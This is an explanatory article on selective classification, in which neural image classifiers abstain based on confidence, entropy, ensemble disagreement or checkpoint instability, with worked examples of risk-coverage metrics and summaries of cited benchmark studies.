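# When a neural classifier should decline to answer: uncertainty, activation magnitude and explanation similarity as abstention criteria

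## How a classifier abstains and how abstention is measured

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Classification with abstention, also called selective classification or classification with a reject option, lets the classifier return no class. An ordinary classifier always outputs one of its classes, even for an X-ray too dark to read or an animal absent from its training data. A system that can abstain can pass such a case to a person or ask for a better image. This is useful wherever a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as in medical diagnosis or fraud detection.

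The classifier computes a confidence score for each input and compares it with a threshold to determine whether to answer. Scores for neural networks draw mainly on three things: how the predicted probability is spread over the classes, how strong the activations behind the predicted class are, and how closely the evidence for the prediction resembles the evidence typical of that class. Each starts from quantities that the network computes while classifying the image.

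### From pixels to probabilities

A convolutional neural network, a standard design for image classification, receives a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer slides small filters across this grid. At each position, it multiplies each filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern. The layer then sets negative sums to zero. The resulting values are the layer's activations, and the next layer applies its own filters to them. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to larger structures such as an ear or a wheel.

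After the last convolutional layer the network usually averages each filter's activations over all positions. This leaves one vector *h*, the penultimate features, which has 512 entries in ResNet-18, a small network common in this field's experiments. The final layer is linear. For each class *k* it holds a vector of weights and a bias, and it computes an unnormalised score, the logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

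The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 1, the softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.844, is the softmax confidence. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Any information in their overall size is therefore lost. The probabilities also sum to one for every image, so the softmax cannot indicate that an image belongs to none of the classes.

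Training adjusts the filters, weights and biases to raise the probability of the correct class on labelled images, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. This loss does not account for abstention, which has to be added separately.

### The selective classifier

A selective classifier is a pair: a classifier *m* and a confidence score *g*. With a threshold τ, it works as follows:

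$$(m,g)(x) = \begin{cases} m(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Softmax confidence is the most obvious choice for *g*, but any score works if it tends to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) split uncertainty estimation into two tasks: ranking predictions by how trustworthy they are, and calibrating confidence so that predictions given a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A threshold on *g* uses only the ranking, so *g* need not be a probability.

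Hasan, Abdar and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed 76 papers on neural networks with a reject option, most of which compute the score from an already trained network. Other designs build abstention into the training, through either an extra class that stands for refusal or a second output that determines whether to answer. One can also place a separate filter in front of the classifier. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that a filter with access only to the image can check whether the image resembles the training data but cannot use the classifier's own pattern of mistakes.

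### Ambiguity and novelty

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) uses the example of a dog-breed classifier whose only classes are husky, Labrador, dachshund and retriever. Such a classifier might receive a photograph of a pale dog, taken from behind in bad light, that could be a Labrador or a retriever. It should abstain because of ambiguity, since the dog belongs to a known class but the image is too unclear to tell which one. It should also abstain on a sharp photograph of a cat, in this case because of novelty, since a cat belongs to none of its classes.

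More training data does little to resolve some ambiguity. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that examples of two classes can overlap in the available features, so no number of training images can separate them, or the chosen type of model may be unable to express the true boundary. Novelty can arise because the training set missed a kind of input, conditions changed after the data was collected, a sensor broke, or an attacker built the image to mislead.

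Early work on the two reasons was also separate. Chow (1957) addressed ambiguity, treating the machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision with weights for errors, rejections and correct recognitions. He returned to the balance between errors and rejections in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Dubuisson and Masson (1993) contrasted this with what they called distance rejection, in which the classifier estimates how densely the known classes together populate each region of the input space and refuses any input that falls where the density is low.

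Papers name these rules differently. *A3SOM, abstained explainable semi-supervised neural network based on self-organizing map* (Creux, Zehraoui and colleagues, 2023) uses "distance rule" for a threshold on the highest class probability and "ambiguity rule" for a threshold on the gap between the top two. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses a single threshold on the highest probability for rejection in general. The A3SOM use of "distance rule" comes from work on networks with sigmoid outputs, where each class gets a separate score between 0 and 1, so all the scores can be low at once. Softmax outputs sum to 1, so a low maximum means that several known classes share the probability, which is closer to ambiguity. A softmax network can also assign high probability to a wrong class when an input belongs to none of its known classes, for example by labelling a cat as a husky when it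 has no cat class.

### Chow's rule

If the true probability of each class given the image were available, the best moment to abstain would follow from a short calculation. Let a correct answer cost 0, a wrong answer 1, and an abstention *c*, somewhere between 0 and 1. Write *P(k | x)* for the true probability that image *x* belongs to class *k*. Answering *k* is wrong with probability 1 − *P(k | x)*, and since an error costs 1, that is also the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable class, at an expected cost of

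$$1 - \max_k P(k \mid x).$$

Abstaining costs *c* whatever the image shows. So abstention is cheaper exactly when *c* is less than this amount, that is, when

$$\max_k P(k \mid x) < 1 - c.$$

Chow's rule weighs the penalty for abstaining, *c*, against the penalty for an error, which is set to 1. If *c* is 0.1, the classifier should answer only when some class has a probability of at least 0.9. Because the rule picks the option with the lower expected penalty for each image, no other rule has a lower expected penalty overall. With two classes, the larger probability is never below 0.5, so the classifier should always answer when *c* is 0.5 or more.

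Chow's 1970 paper adds that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate alone. An image at the threshold has a probability *c* of being misclassified. Tightening the threshold slightly therefore lowers the error rate, counted over all images, by *c* times the share of newly rejected images. Adding up these steps gives the error rate at any threshold without labels, provided again that the probabilities are true.

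The rule's weak point is that it needs the true class probabilities. Chow's 1957 paper took the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise as given, but a network's softmax output is only an estimate of *P(k | x)*, learned from a finite sample by a procedure that may push it too high. If the true probability of the top class is 0.7 and the network outputs 0.95, the rule with *c* = 0.1 answers, for an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for abstaining.

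If every estimate were distorted in the same way, changing the threshold would correct the problem, since the images would keep their order. Uneven distortion is more harmful. If a network is overconfident about huskies and underconfident about dachshunds, a single threshold treats images with quite different chances of error alike. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a threshold for each class. Novel inputs are an even worse problem because the rule's derivation assumes that one of the known classes is correct. For the cat, every answer is an error, however high the highest estimated probability is.

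### Coverage, risk and the area under the curve

Without true probabilities, the only way to judge an abstention rule is to run it on labelled test data. Two numbers describe the result at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of the *N* test inputs that the classifier answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers}}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{answers}}$$

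The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls from its highest useful value, where coverage is near zero, to its lowest, where coverage is one. (Some papers plot accuracy instead of risk, or the rejection rate instead of coverage.) Geifman and colleagues drew one for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using softmax confidence as the score. The risk was about 0.29 when the network classified all 10,000 test images and about 0.06 when it classified only the half with the highest confidence.

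To compare scores across all thresholds, they averaged the selective risk over every coverage level, which gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Lower is better. A classifier with more errors has a larger area whichever score is used, so they subtracted the area for a perfect ranking, which places every correct prediction above every wrong one, to get the excess area (E-AURC). On their CIFAR-100 network, a perfect ranking would have kept the risk at zero up to a coverage of 0.71 and had an area of about 0.048.

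The perfect ranking is a demanding standard because it comes from sorting the predictions using the true labels. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trace the gap between real classifiers and this bound to five sources, and note that the bound assumes labels free of intrinsic noise. No real score can reach it on ambiguous images.

The table ranks ten example predictions from most to least confident, with errors at ranks 4 and 9. Each row shows the result when the classifier gives that prediction and all those above it, and abstains on the rest. The last column shows the generalised risk, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of inputs, including the rejected ones.

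| Rank | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | right | 0.7 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | right | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | right | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
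| Average | | | 0.131 | 0.09 |

The AURC is the average of the selective risks, about 0.131. A perfect ranking would put the errors at ranks 9 and 10. Its selective risk would be zero up to rank 8, then 1/9, then 2/10, for an area of 0.031, so the E-AURC is about 0.100. The curve is not monotone. Abstaining on the last two predictions lowers the risk from 0.2 to 0.125, but abstaining on four more doubles it to 0.25, because the confident error at rank 4 is now one of only four answers.

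That one error accounts for most of the AURC. Moving it from rank 4 to rank 1 raises the AURC from 0.131 to 0.314, although only one prediction has changed places. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this a defect. They replace the selective risk with the generalised risk and average it over all coverage levels, which gives the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). In the example, the same move raises the AUGRC only from 0.09 to 0.12. Each step an error moves up the ranking adds the same amount to the AUGRC, whereas in the AURC a step near the top adds far more than one near the bottom.

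The remaining common measure, AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For failure detection, the task of ranking a model's correct predictions above its wrong ones, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has eight correct predictions and two errors, hence 16 pairs. Three correct predictions outrank the error at rank 4 and seven outrank the one at rank 9, so the AUROC is 10/16, or 0.625. Traub and colleagues derive a formula that ties this to the AUGRC, with *a* for the accuracy at full coverage:

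$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

It gives 0.08 here. The gap to 0.09 comes from averaging over just ten coverage levels where the formula integrates over a continuum, and it shrinks as the test set grows. (The same holds for the perfect ranking's AURC, where an integral would give 0.021 instead of 0.031.)

AUROC can also mislead, because it ignores how many errors the classifier makes. If the prediction at rank 10 had also been wrong, the classifier would be strictly worse, yet its AUROC would rise from 0.625 to 0.81, since the extra error is easy to spot at the bottom of the list. E-AURC would also improve, from 0.100 to 0.076, while AURC and AUGRC would get worse, as they should. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gave this flaw in AUROC as a reason to prefer AURC whenever a method changes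 the classifier as well as the score. Two years later, Traub and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, switched from AURC to AUGRC.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by both measures, and the top three differed between the measures on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, one method had a better AURC than another that classified more accurately and ranked its predictions better by confidence. A handful of very confident errors, out of 446 errors in total, caused this result. The images involved were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC can therefore depend heavily on a few labelling mistakes in the test set.

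Selective risk is still useful when the threshold is fixed. A patient whose scan the system has answered wants to know how often such answers are wrong, and the generalised risk would understate this because its denominator includes the rejected scans. Both risks are estimated from a finite sample, and at low coverage the estimates can rest on very few answers. This is one reason why people who must promise a certain level of risk use statistical guarantees instead of the raw curve.

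### Detecting failures and detecting outliers

Much of the research on confidence scores tests whether the score separates images like the training data from out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data and often belong to a class the model never saw. This is a different task from separating right predictions from wrong ones, but AUROC is the usual measure for both, so two papers can report the same statistic for different tasks.

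Jaeger and colleagues distinguish failure detection from out-of-distribution detection by the label each uses. Failure detection uses a failure label, which records whether the classifier got an image wrong, while out-of-distribution detection uses an outlier label, which depends only on where the image came from. They imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. The two labels agree on a photograph of a meerkat or a house number, since each is an outlier and any answer to it is a failure. An ape of a breed missing from the training data may also count as an outlier, but the classifier may correctly output "ape", in which case abstaining discards a correct answer. An ordinary bear that the classifier mistakes for an ape is a failure but not an outlier, so a score does better on the outlier test if it lets the error through.

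Whether an image counts as an outlier is also partly subjective when the classes stay the same and only the lighting, the camera or the breed changes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to catch a classifier's errors should test for errors directly. That seems right for most uses of abstention. The outlier test is still informative for images from new classes, where every answer is wrong by definition.

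A network that is better at detecting outliers can be worse at flagging its own mistakes, so testing only on outliers can favor the wrong network. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as outliers and slightly more accurate on the familiar images. But its AURC was higher, which showed that its softmax confidence was worse at ranking its own errors.

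Li and colleagues propose to test both abilities on one mixed set. They count coverage over the familiar images alone and treat every answer to an outlier as an error:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers on familiar images} + \text{answers on outliers}}{\text{all answers}}$$

A system might answer 80 of 100 familiar images, four of them wrongly, and also answer 20 outliers. Its selective risk would be 5% on the familiar images and 24% on the mixed set, where every answered outlier counts as an error. The second figure depends on how many outliers the tester added, so it can be compared only between systems tested on the same mixture.

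They also allow for a system with two scores, one aimed at outliers and one at errors, each with its own threshold. The system answers only if both scores are high enough. They define DS-F1 ("double scoring") to measure how well this works. Precision is the share of answers that are right, recall is the share of familiar images that get a right answer, and DS-F1 is the highest harmonic mean of the two over all pairs of thresholds. Either threshold can be set so low that it never applies, which leaves only the other score in use, so DS-F1 cannot fall below the best result of either score alone. A small advantage on this measure is therefore weak evidence that the second score would help on new data.

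### Comparing rules at equal coverage

Hasan and colleagues remark that a classifier can reach almost any accuracy by rejecting nearly everything. A low error rate among the answers therefore means little unless we also know how many inputs the classifier answered. On the CIFAR-100 curve, the same network with the same score has a risk of 0.06 when it answers half the images and 0.29 when it answers all of them.

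Abstention scores cannot be compared fairly by giving them equal thresholds, because they are on different scales. A softmax confidence of 0.9 does not mean the same thing as a similarity of 0.9 between two explanations, and logits have no upper limit. The fair procedure is to sort the same test predictions by each score, keep the same share from the top, and count the errors among those kept. Ideally, the classifier is also the same, so that all the curves of error against coverage meet at full coverage and any difference at lower coverage is due to the score.

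Even then, which score is better can depend on the chosen coverage. Suppose a second score ranks the same ten predictions with the errors at ranks 6 and 7 instead of 4 and 9. It has the same AUROC (0.625) and AUGRC (0.09) as the first score but a lower AURC (0.112). At a coverage of 0.5, the risk is 0 for the second score and 0.2 for the first. At 0.8, it is 0.25 for the second and 0.125 for the first. The second score would therefore suit a clinic with enough staff to review half of its scans, while the first would suit one that can review only a fifth.

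## Abstaining on the uncertainty of the predicted probabilities

The most widely used abstention scores use only the classifier's output probabilities. The classifier answers if nearly all the probability is on one class and abstains if several classes share it. The simplest scores come from a single forward pass (one run of the network on the image). Other scores take more computation because they use several networks, or several slightly different runs of one network, so they also reflect how much the outputs vary.

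### Scores from one forward pass

Write $p_{(1)}$ for the largest class probability and $p_{(2)}$ for the second largest. The three standard scores are

$$\text{confidence} = p_{(1)}, \qquad \text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k .$$

The entropy *H* measures how widely the probability is spread across the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln *K* nats when *K* classes share it equally. Since high entropy means low trust, the classifier abstains when *H* is above a threshold.

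The margin can also be the difference between the top two logits. This equals $\ln(p_{(1)}/p_{(2)})$, so it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which makes near-certain predictions easier to tell apart. With two classes, top probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 differ by less than 0.001, but their logit margins are 6.9 and 11.5.

With only two classes all these scores rank images identically, because the larger probability determines everything else. With more classes they can disagree. Suppose the dog-breed classifier gives these outputs for three photographs:

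| Image | Labrador | Retriever | Husky | Dachshund | Confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.18 |

From most to least trusted, the order is B, A, C by confidence; B, C, A by margin; and A, B, C by entropy. A classifier that had to reject one of the three would reject A if it used margin, and C if it used confidence or entropy.

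If the probabilities were correct, the answer "Labrador" would be wrong 39% of the time on A, 36% on B and 45% on C, so ranking by confidence, as in Chow's rule, would put them in the right order. Margin and entropy can catch errors better than confidence only if the probabilities are systematically wrong. For example, a network might overestimate its top probability whenever two breeds look alike, and then the small margin on A would be a useful warning. Entropy also has a use beyond catching errors. It is low on A because the network has almost excluded two breeds, which matters if the system can return a short list or if mistaking a Labrador for a retriever does little harm.

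None of the three scores helps with a confident error. If a four-class network assigns a probability of 0.99 to "husky" for an image of a cat, the margin is at least 0.98 and the entropy at most 0.07, so all three scores favour answering.

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, describe one attempt to get around this problem, a method called ConfidNet. It is based on the probability that the network gives to the *true* class. When a network wrongly predicts husky with probability 0.8, the true class has at most 0.2, so this low value would reveal the error even though the softmax confidence is high. The true class is unknown at test time, so ConfidNet trains a second network to estimate this probability. The estimate can also be wrong, and the second network has to learn from whatever mistakes the first one made on the available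 labelled data.

### Scores from several forward passes

A single trained network gives one estimate of the class probabilities. Another network that fits the training data equally well might give a different one. Bayesian statistics handles this by averaging over all possible settings of the weights *w*, each counted according to how plausible it is given the training data *D*:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)$$

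The integral is intractable for a network with millions of weights, so in practice one approximates it by averaging the outputs of *M* networks. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain those networks.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on abstention, uses ten. The classifier averages their softmax outputs and takes the largest entry of the average as its confidence score. If three members of an ensemble give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 for "husky" in a two-class problem, the confidence score is 0.65, whereas the first member alone would have answered with a confidence of 0.95.

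The order of averaging and taking the maximum matters. Pugnana and colleagues define an ensemble score that takes each member's largest probability first and then averages them. In the example, this gives (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.90)/3, or about 0.92, because the third member is also confident, but in the other class. This version therefore ignores disagreement over which class is right. Both versions are called softmax response applied to an ensemble, so results for one may not apply to the other.

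**Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at test time. The network processes the same image many times, each time with different units switched off, and the classifier averages the softmax outputs as if they came from an ensemble. This requires training only one network, but it must contain dropout layers. The thinned networks share almost all their weights, so their mistakes probably overlap more than those of separately trained networks.

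**Bayesian neural networks.** A Bayesian network replaces each weight with a probability distribution, usually a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. The ideal distribution is $p(w \mid D)$, which nobody can compute exactly, so variational inference fits a simpler distribution $q(w)$ by minimising

$$\text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(D \mid w)\big].$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises *q* for differing from the distribution assumed before training. The second term rewards weights that fit the training labels. At test time the program draws several sets of weights from *q*, runs the image through each network, and uses the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty.

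Maier and Riess (2024), in *Reliable Out-of-Distribution Recognition of Synthetic Images*, built such a network to tell photographs from computer-generated images. Abstention suits this problem because new image generators appear constantly and a forensic analyst rarely knows how a file was compressed or resized beforehand. The network stored a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, so it had about twice as many parameters as an ordinary one, and the researchers used 20 draws per test image. They also added noise to training images and trained the network to be uncertain about the results, because the training labels alone don't force the outputs to vary on unfamiliar inputs. Maier and Riess report that the network detected synthetic images about as well as the best existing detectors and made more reliable predictions on out-of-distribution images.

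**Agreement among checkpoints.** Training a network takes many small steps, and engineers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Rabanser uses these copies as a free substitute for an ensemble. For each test image, the method compares the class predicted at each checkpoint with the final prediction. Let $a_t$ be 1 if checkpoint *t* of *T* predicts a different class from the final network and 0 if it predicts the same one. The instability score is

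$$g(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{k} a_t(x),$$

and the classifier abstains if it is too high. The exponent *k* makes late disagreements count for more. With four checkpoints and *k* = 2, a disagreement at the first checkpoint adds 0.06 and one at the third adds 0.56. Rabanser found that values of *k* between 1 and 3 worked best.

The idea comes from research on training examples, which found that networks settle early on their predictions for easy examples and keep changing them for hard ones. Rabanser's experiments suggest that the same holds for test images. Checkpoints' disagreement with the final label fell towards zero over training for images the final network classified correctly, and stayed higher for the ones it got wrong. Rabanser acknowledges in the thesis that a very large network may converge to almost the same solution at every late checkpoint, leaving the method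 no disagreement to measure. Checkpoints from one training run also tend to stay in one region of possible weights, whereas separately trained networks can end up in distant regions.

An ensemble is only a sample of the networks that would fit the data. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) requires agreement among all final layers that meet two conditions. Each layer must classify the labelled images correctly by at least a given margin, and that margin must not change faster than a fixed rate across the feature space.

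Suppose a labelled husky has a logit margin of at least 2 over every other class, and the margin can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. An unlabelled image at distance 1.5 then has a husky margin of at least 0.5, so every permitted classifier labels it a husky. At distance 3 the bound falls to −1, so this husky no longer determines the label, and the system abstains unless another labelled image does. The method assumes that all the images to be classified are available in advance. It guarantees only that the permitted classifiers agree, so if the feature space places a cat next to the huskies, they will all label it a husky.

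### Splitting the entropy into ambiguity and disagreement

Suppose a two-member ensemble sorts images into two classes. On one image the members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). On another, both output (0.5, 0.5). The average is (0.5, 0.5) for both images, so the confidence, margin and entropy computed from it are identical. But the members' predictions for the first image are fairly confident and conflicting, while their predictions for the second are the same and uncertain.

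The entropy of the average splits into two parts that tell these cases apart. With $\bar p$ for the average of the members' outputs $p_m$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

The disagreement is the members' average divergence from their common mean, so it is never negative. In the first case each member has an entropy of 0.325 nats and the total is 0.693, which leaves 0.368 for disagreement. In the second case each member has an entropy of 0.693, equal to the total, so the disagreement is zero.

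Researchers usually match the two parts to the two reasons for abstaining. They interpret average entropy as ambiguity in the image itself, called aleatoric or data uncertainty, which more training images would not remove. They interpret disagreement as a lack of relevant training data, called epistemic or model uncertainty, and therefore as a sign of novelty. A clinic could take a sharper scan when the image is ambiguous and send the case to a specialist when it is novel.

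The split matters less for deciding whether to answer. If the averaged probabilities are right, either answer is wrong half the time on both images, and the classifier should abstain on both whenever the penalty for abstaining is below 0.5. The split is useful if the probabilities are unreliable in one of the two situations, or if the next step depends on the cause of the uncertainty.

Several recent results cast doubt on the usual reading. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, identified inconsistencies in the two measures and questioned whether the total should be a sum of two such parts. One difficulty appears in a large ensemble whose members' probabilities for the first class are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which strongly suggests that the model has learned nothing about the image. The total is again 0.693 nats, but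 the average entropy is 0.5 and the disagreement only 0.193. By this measure, the two members that contradict each other at 0.9 and 0.1 have almost twice the model uncertainty. The average entropy of 0.5 also seems to indicate considerable ambiguity in the image, about which the ensemble has no information.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found none that gave two properly separate estimates of uncertainty.

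An experiment by Rabanser shows that checkpoints can disagree because of ambiguity alone. He generated two clouds of points, one per class, trained a linear classifier on them, and moved the clouds closer together. When the clouds overlapped, the decision boundary jumped around between training steps, and the checkpoints disagreed over a large region, even though the points there were not novel. Rabanser therefore treats checkpoint disagreement as a sign of both kinds of uncertainty. His score responds to ambiguity partly because it counts changes of label. Two checkpoints with outputs of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) disagree completely by that count, while the disagreement term of the entropy is only 0.0002 nats.

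Disagreement can also be low on novel images. If all ten members of an ensemble have learned that pointed ears mean husky, they may all label the cat a husky with high confidence, leaving both parts of the entropy close to zero. Low disagreement is therefore poor evidence that an image is familiar, even though high disagreement is a reasonable warning that the training data did not determine the label.

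### How well the simple scores rank errors

Softmax confidence alone works rather well on easy tasks. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) show that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified about 5% of all test images, but only about 0.5% of the 80% on which it was most confident.

Their main study was much larger, covering 523 networks that others had trained on ImageNet. They measured how well each network's softmax confidence ranked its errors below its correct predictions. Since the networks differed widely in accuracy, they used AUROC and the largest coverage at which each network could keep a required accuracy.

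Results varied widely between networks. The best came from some of the vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. One of them reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images with the highest confidence, and 95% on the top 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, did not reach 95% at any coverage. Some of its errors must therefore have been among its most confident predictions, so a threshold high enough to remove them would also have discarded nearly all its other predictions.

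Someone choosing a model by overall accuracy would have missed this problem. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate on the full test set than a smaller transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, and had the better AURC. But the transformer kept its accuracy above 95% at every coverage below 50%. The better choice again depends on how many images one can reject.

Larger and more accurate networks had better AUROC in the DLA family but worse AUROC in the XCiT family, so size did not reliably predict AUROC either.

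Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that had the same design but differed in one element of training. Knowledge distillation helped most. It trains a network to reproduce a teacher network's output probabilities, in addition to or instead of the plain labels, and it almost always raised AUROC, even when the teacher itself ranked its errors badly. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant after training, also improved the ranking in most cases. These paired comparisons are more convincing than the ones between designs, because public networks also differ in training data, image size and many other settings, any of which could explain a transformer's advantage.

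Galil and colleagues varied the network and mostly kept the score fixed. Pugnana and colleagues instead varied the method, comparing 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. Earlier comparisons had used at most seven methods and ten datasets. The methods included scores computed from an already trained network, such as softmax confidence and ensembles, and networks with abstention built into their training. They were judged on five criteria, including the selective error rate, whether the actual coverage matched the intended coverage, and which classes the rejected inputs came from.

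On most tasks, most of the methods did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and which one performed best depended on the criterion. This does not prove that the methods are equally good, since a test across very varied datasets can miss a real but modest advantage. But a team with an ordinary trained classifier has little reason to rebuild it around abstention before trying softmax confidence. Some of the methods in the benchmark even train the network with an abstention class or a second output, then ignore that output and threshold the softmax confidence, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2023 as an improvement on the original designs.

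### Confidence and entropy on brain scans

In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, Alshamlan (2026) tested a rule that withholds a prediction if either the confidence is below 0.6 or the entropy is above 1.0 nat. The classifier was LLaVA-Med, a medical model for images and text, which she had adapted to sort MRI slices into three tumour types and "no tumour".

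For the dog-breed outputs above, which also involve four classes, this rule would accept the prediction for image A and withhold those for B and C. It would withhold B because of entropy alone, although B has the highest confidence of the three. Such cases cannot be common, because with four classes entropy cannot exceed 1.0 when confidence is above about 0.67. The entropy condition can therefore withhold extra predictions only when their confidence is between 0.60 and 0.67, so the rule is close to a plain confidence threshold.

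On 1,000 test images the classifier made 34 errors. The rule withheld 18 predictions, of which 12 were wrong and 6 right.

| | Answers | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 1,000 | 34 | 3.40% |
| 18 withheld at random (expected) | 982 | 33.4 | 3.40% |
| 18 withheld by the rule | 982 | 22 | 2.24% |
| 18 withheld by a perfect ranking | 982 | 16 | 1.63% |

The rule thus achieved about two thirds of the reduction possible with 18 rejections. Two in three withheld predictions were errors, compared with one in 45 of those issued, so the withheld scans would be worth a radiologist's time to review. But 22 of the 34 errors were still issued. A clinic would have to lower its coverage further to catch them, and how much further is unknown.

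Alshamlan's records contained only summary figures, not the probabilities for each image, so she could not draw a risk-coverage curve or test confidence and entropy separately. She shows that the same counts are compatible with an AUROC anywhere from 0.351 to 0.996. The records also do not show which images she used to choose the two thresholds. If they included the test images, the result is too favourable. The dataset does not identify patients, so several slices may come from one person, and the uncertainty about the two-thirds figure (a 95% interval of 42% to 88%) is probably larger than stated. The study is decent evidence that errors in a recent medical model are concentrated among its low-confidence predictions, but weak evidence about how much abstaining would help elsewhere.

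### What an ensemble gains and what it costs

Rabanser made the most direct recent comparison of one network with several. He trained ResNet-18 networks on four image datasets and computed four scores: the softmax confidence of one network, the averaged confidence of a ten-member ensemble, the instability across one network's checkpoints, and that instability averaged over all ten members. He matched the methods' accuracy at full coverage, so the comparison excludes any gain in plain accuracy from averaging ten networks. The table gives the selective risk in per cent, averaged over five runs.

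| Dataset | Coverage | One network | Ensemble of ten | Checkpoints | Ensemble and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| | 80% | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| | 50% | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 24.9 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| | 80% | 17.9 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 15.0 |
| | 50% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 100% | 18.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
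| | 80% | 12.9 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
| | 50% | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 100% | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| | 80% | 12.4 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| | 50% | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

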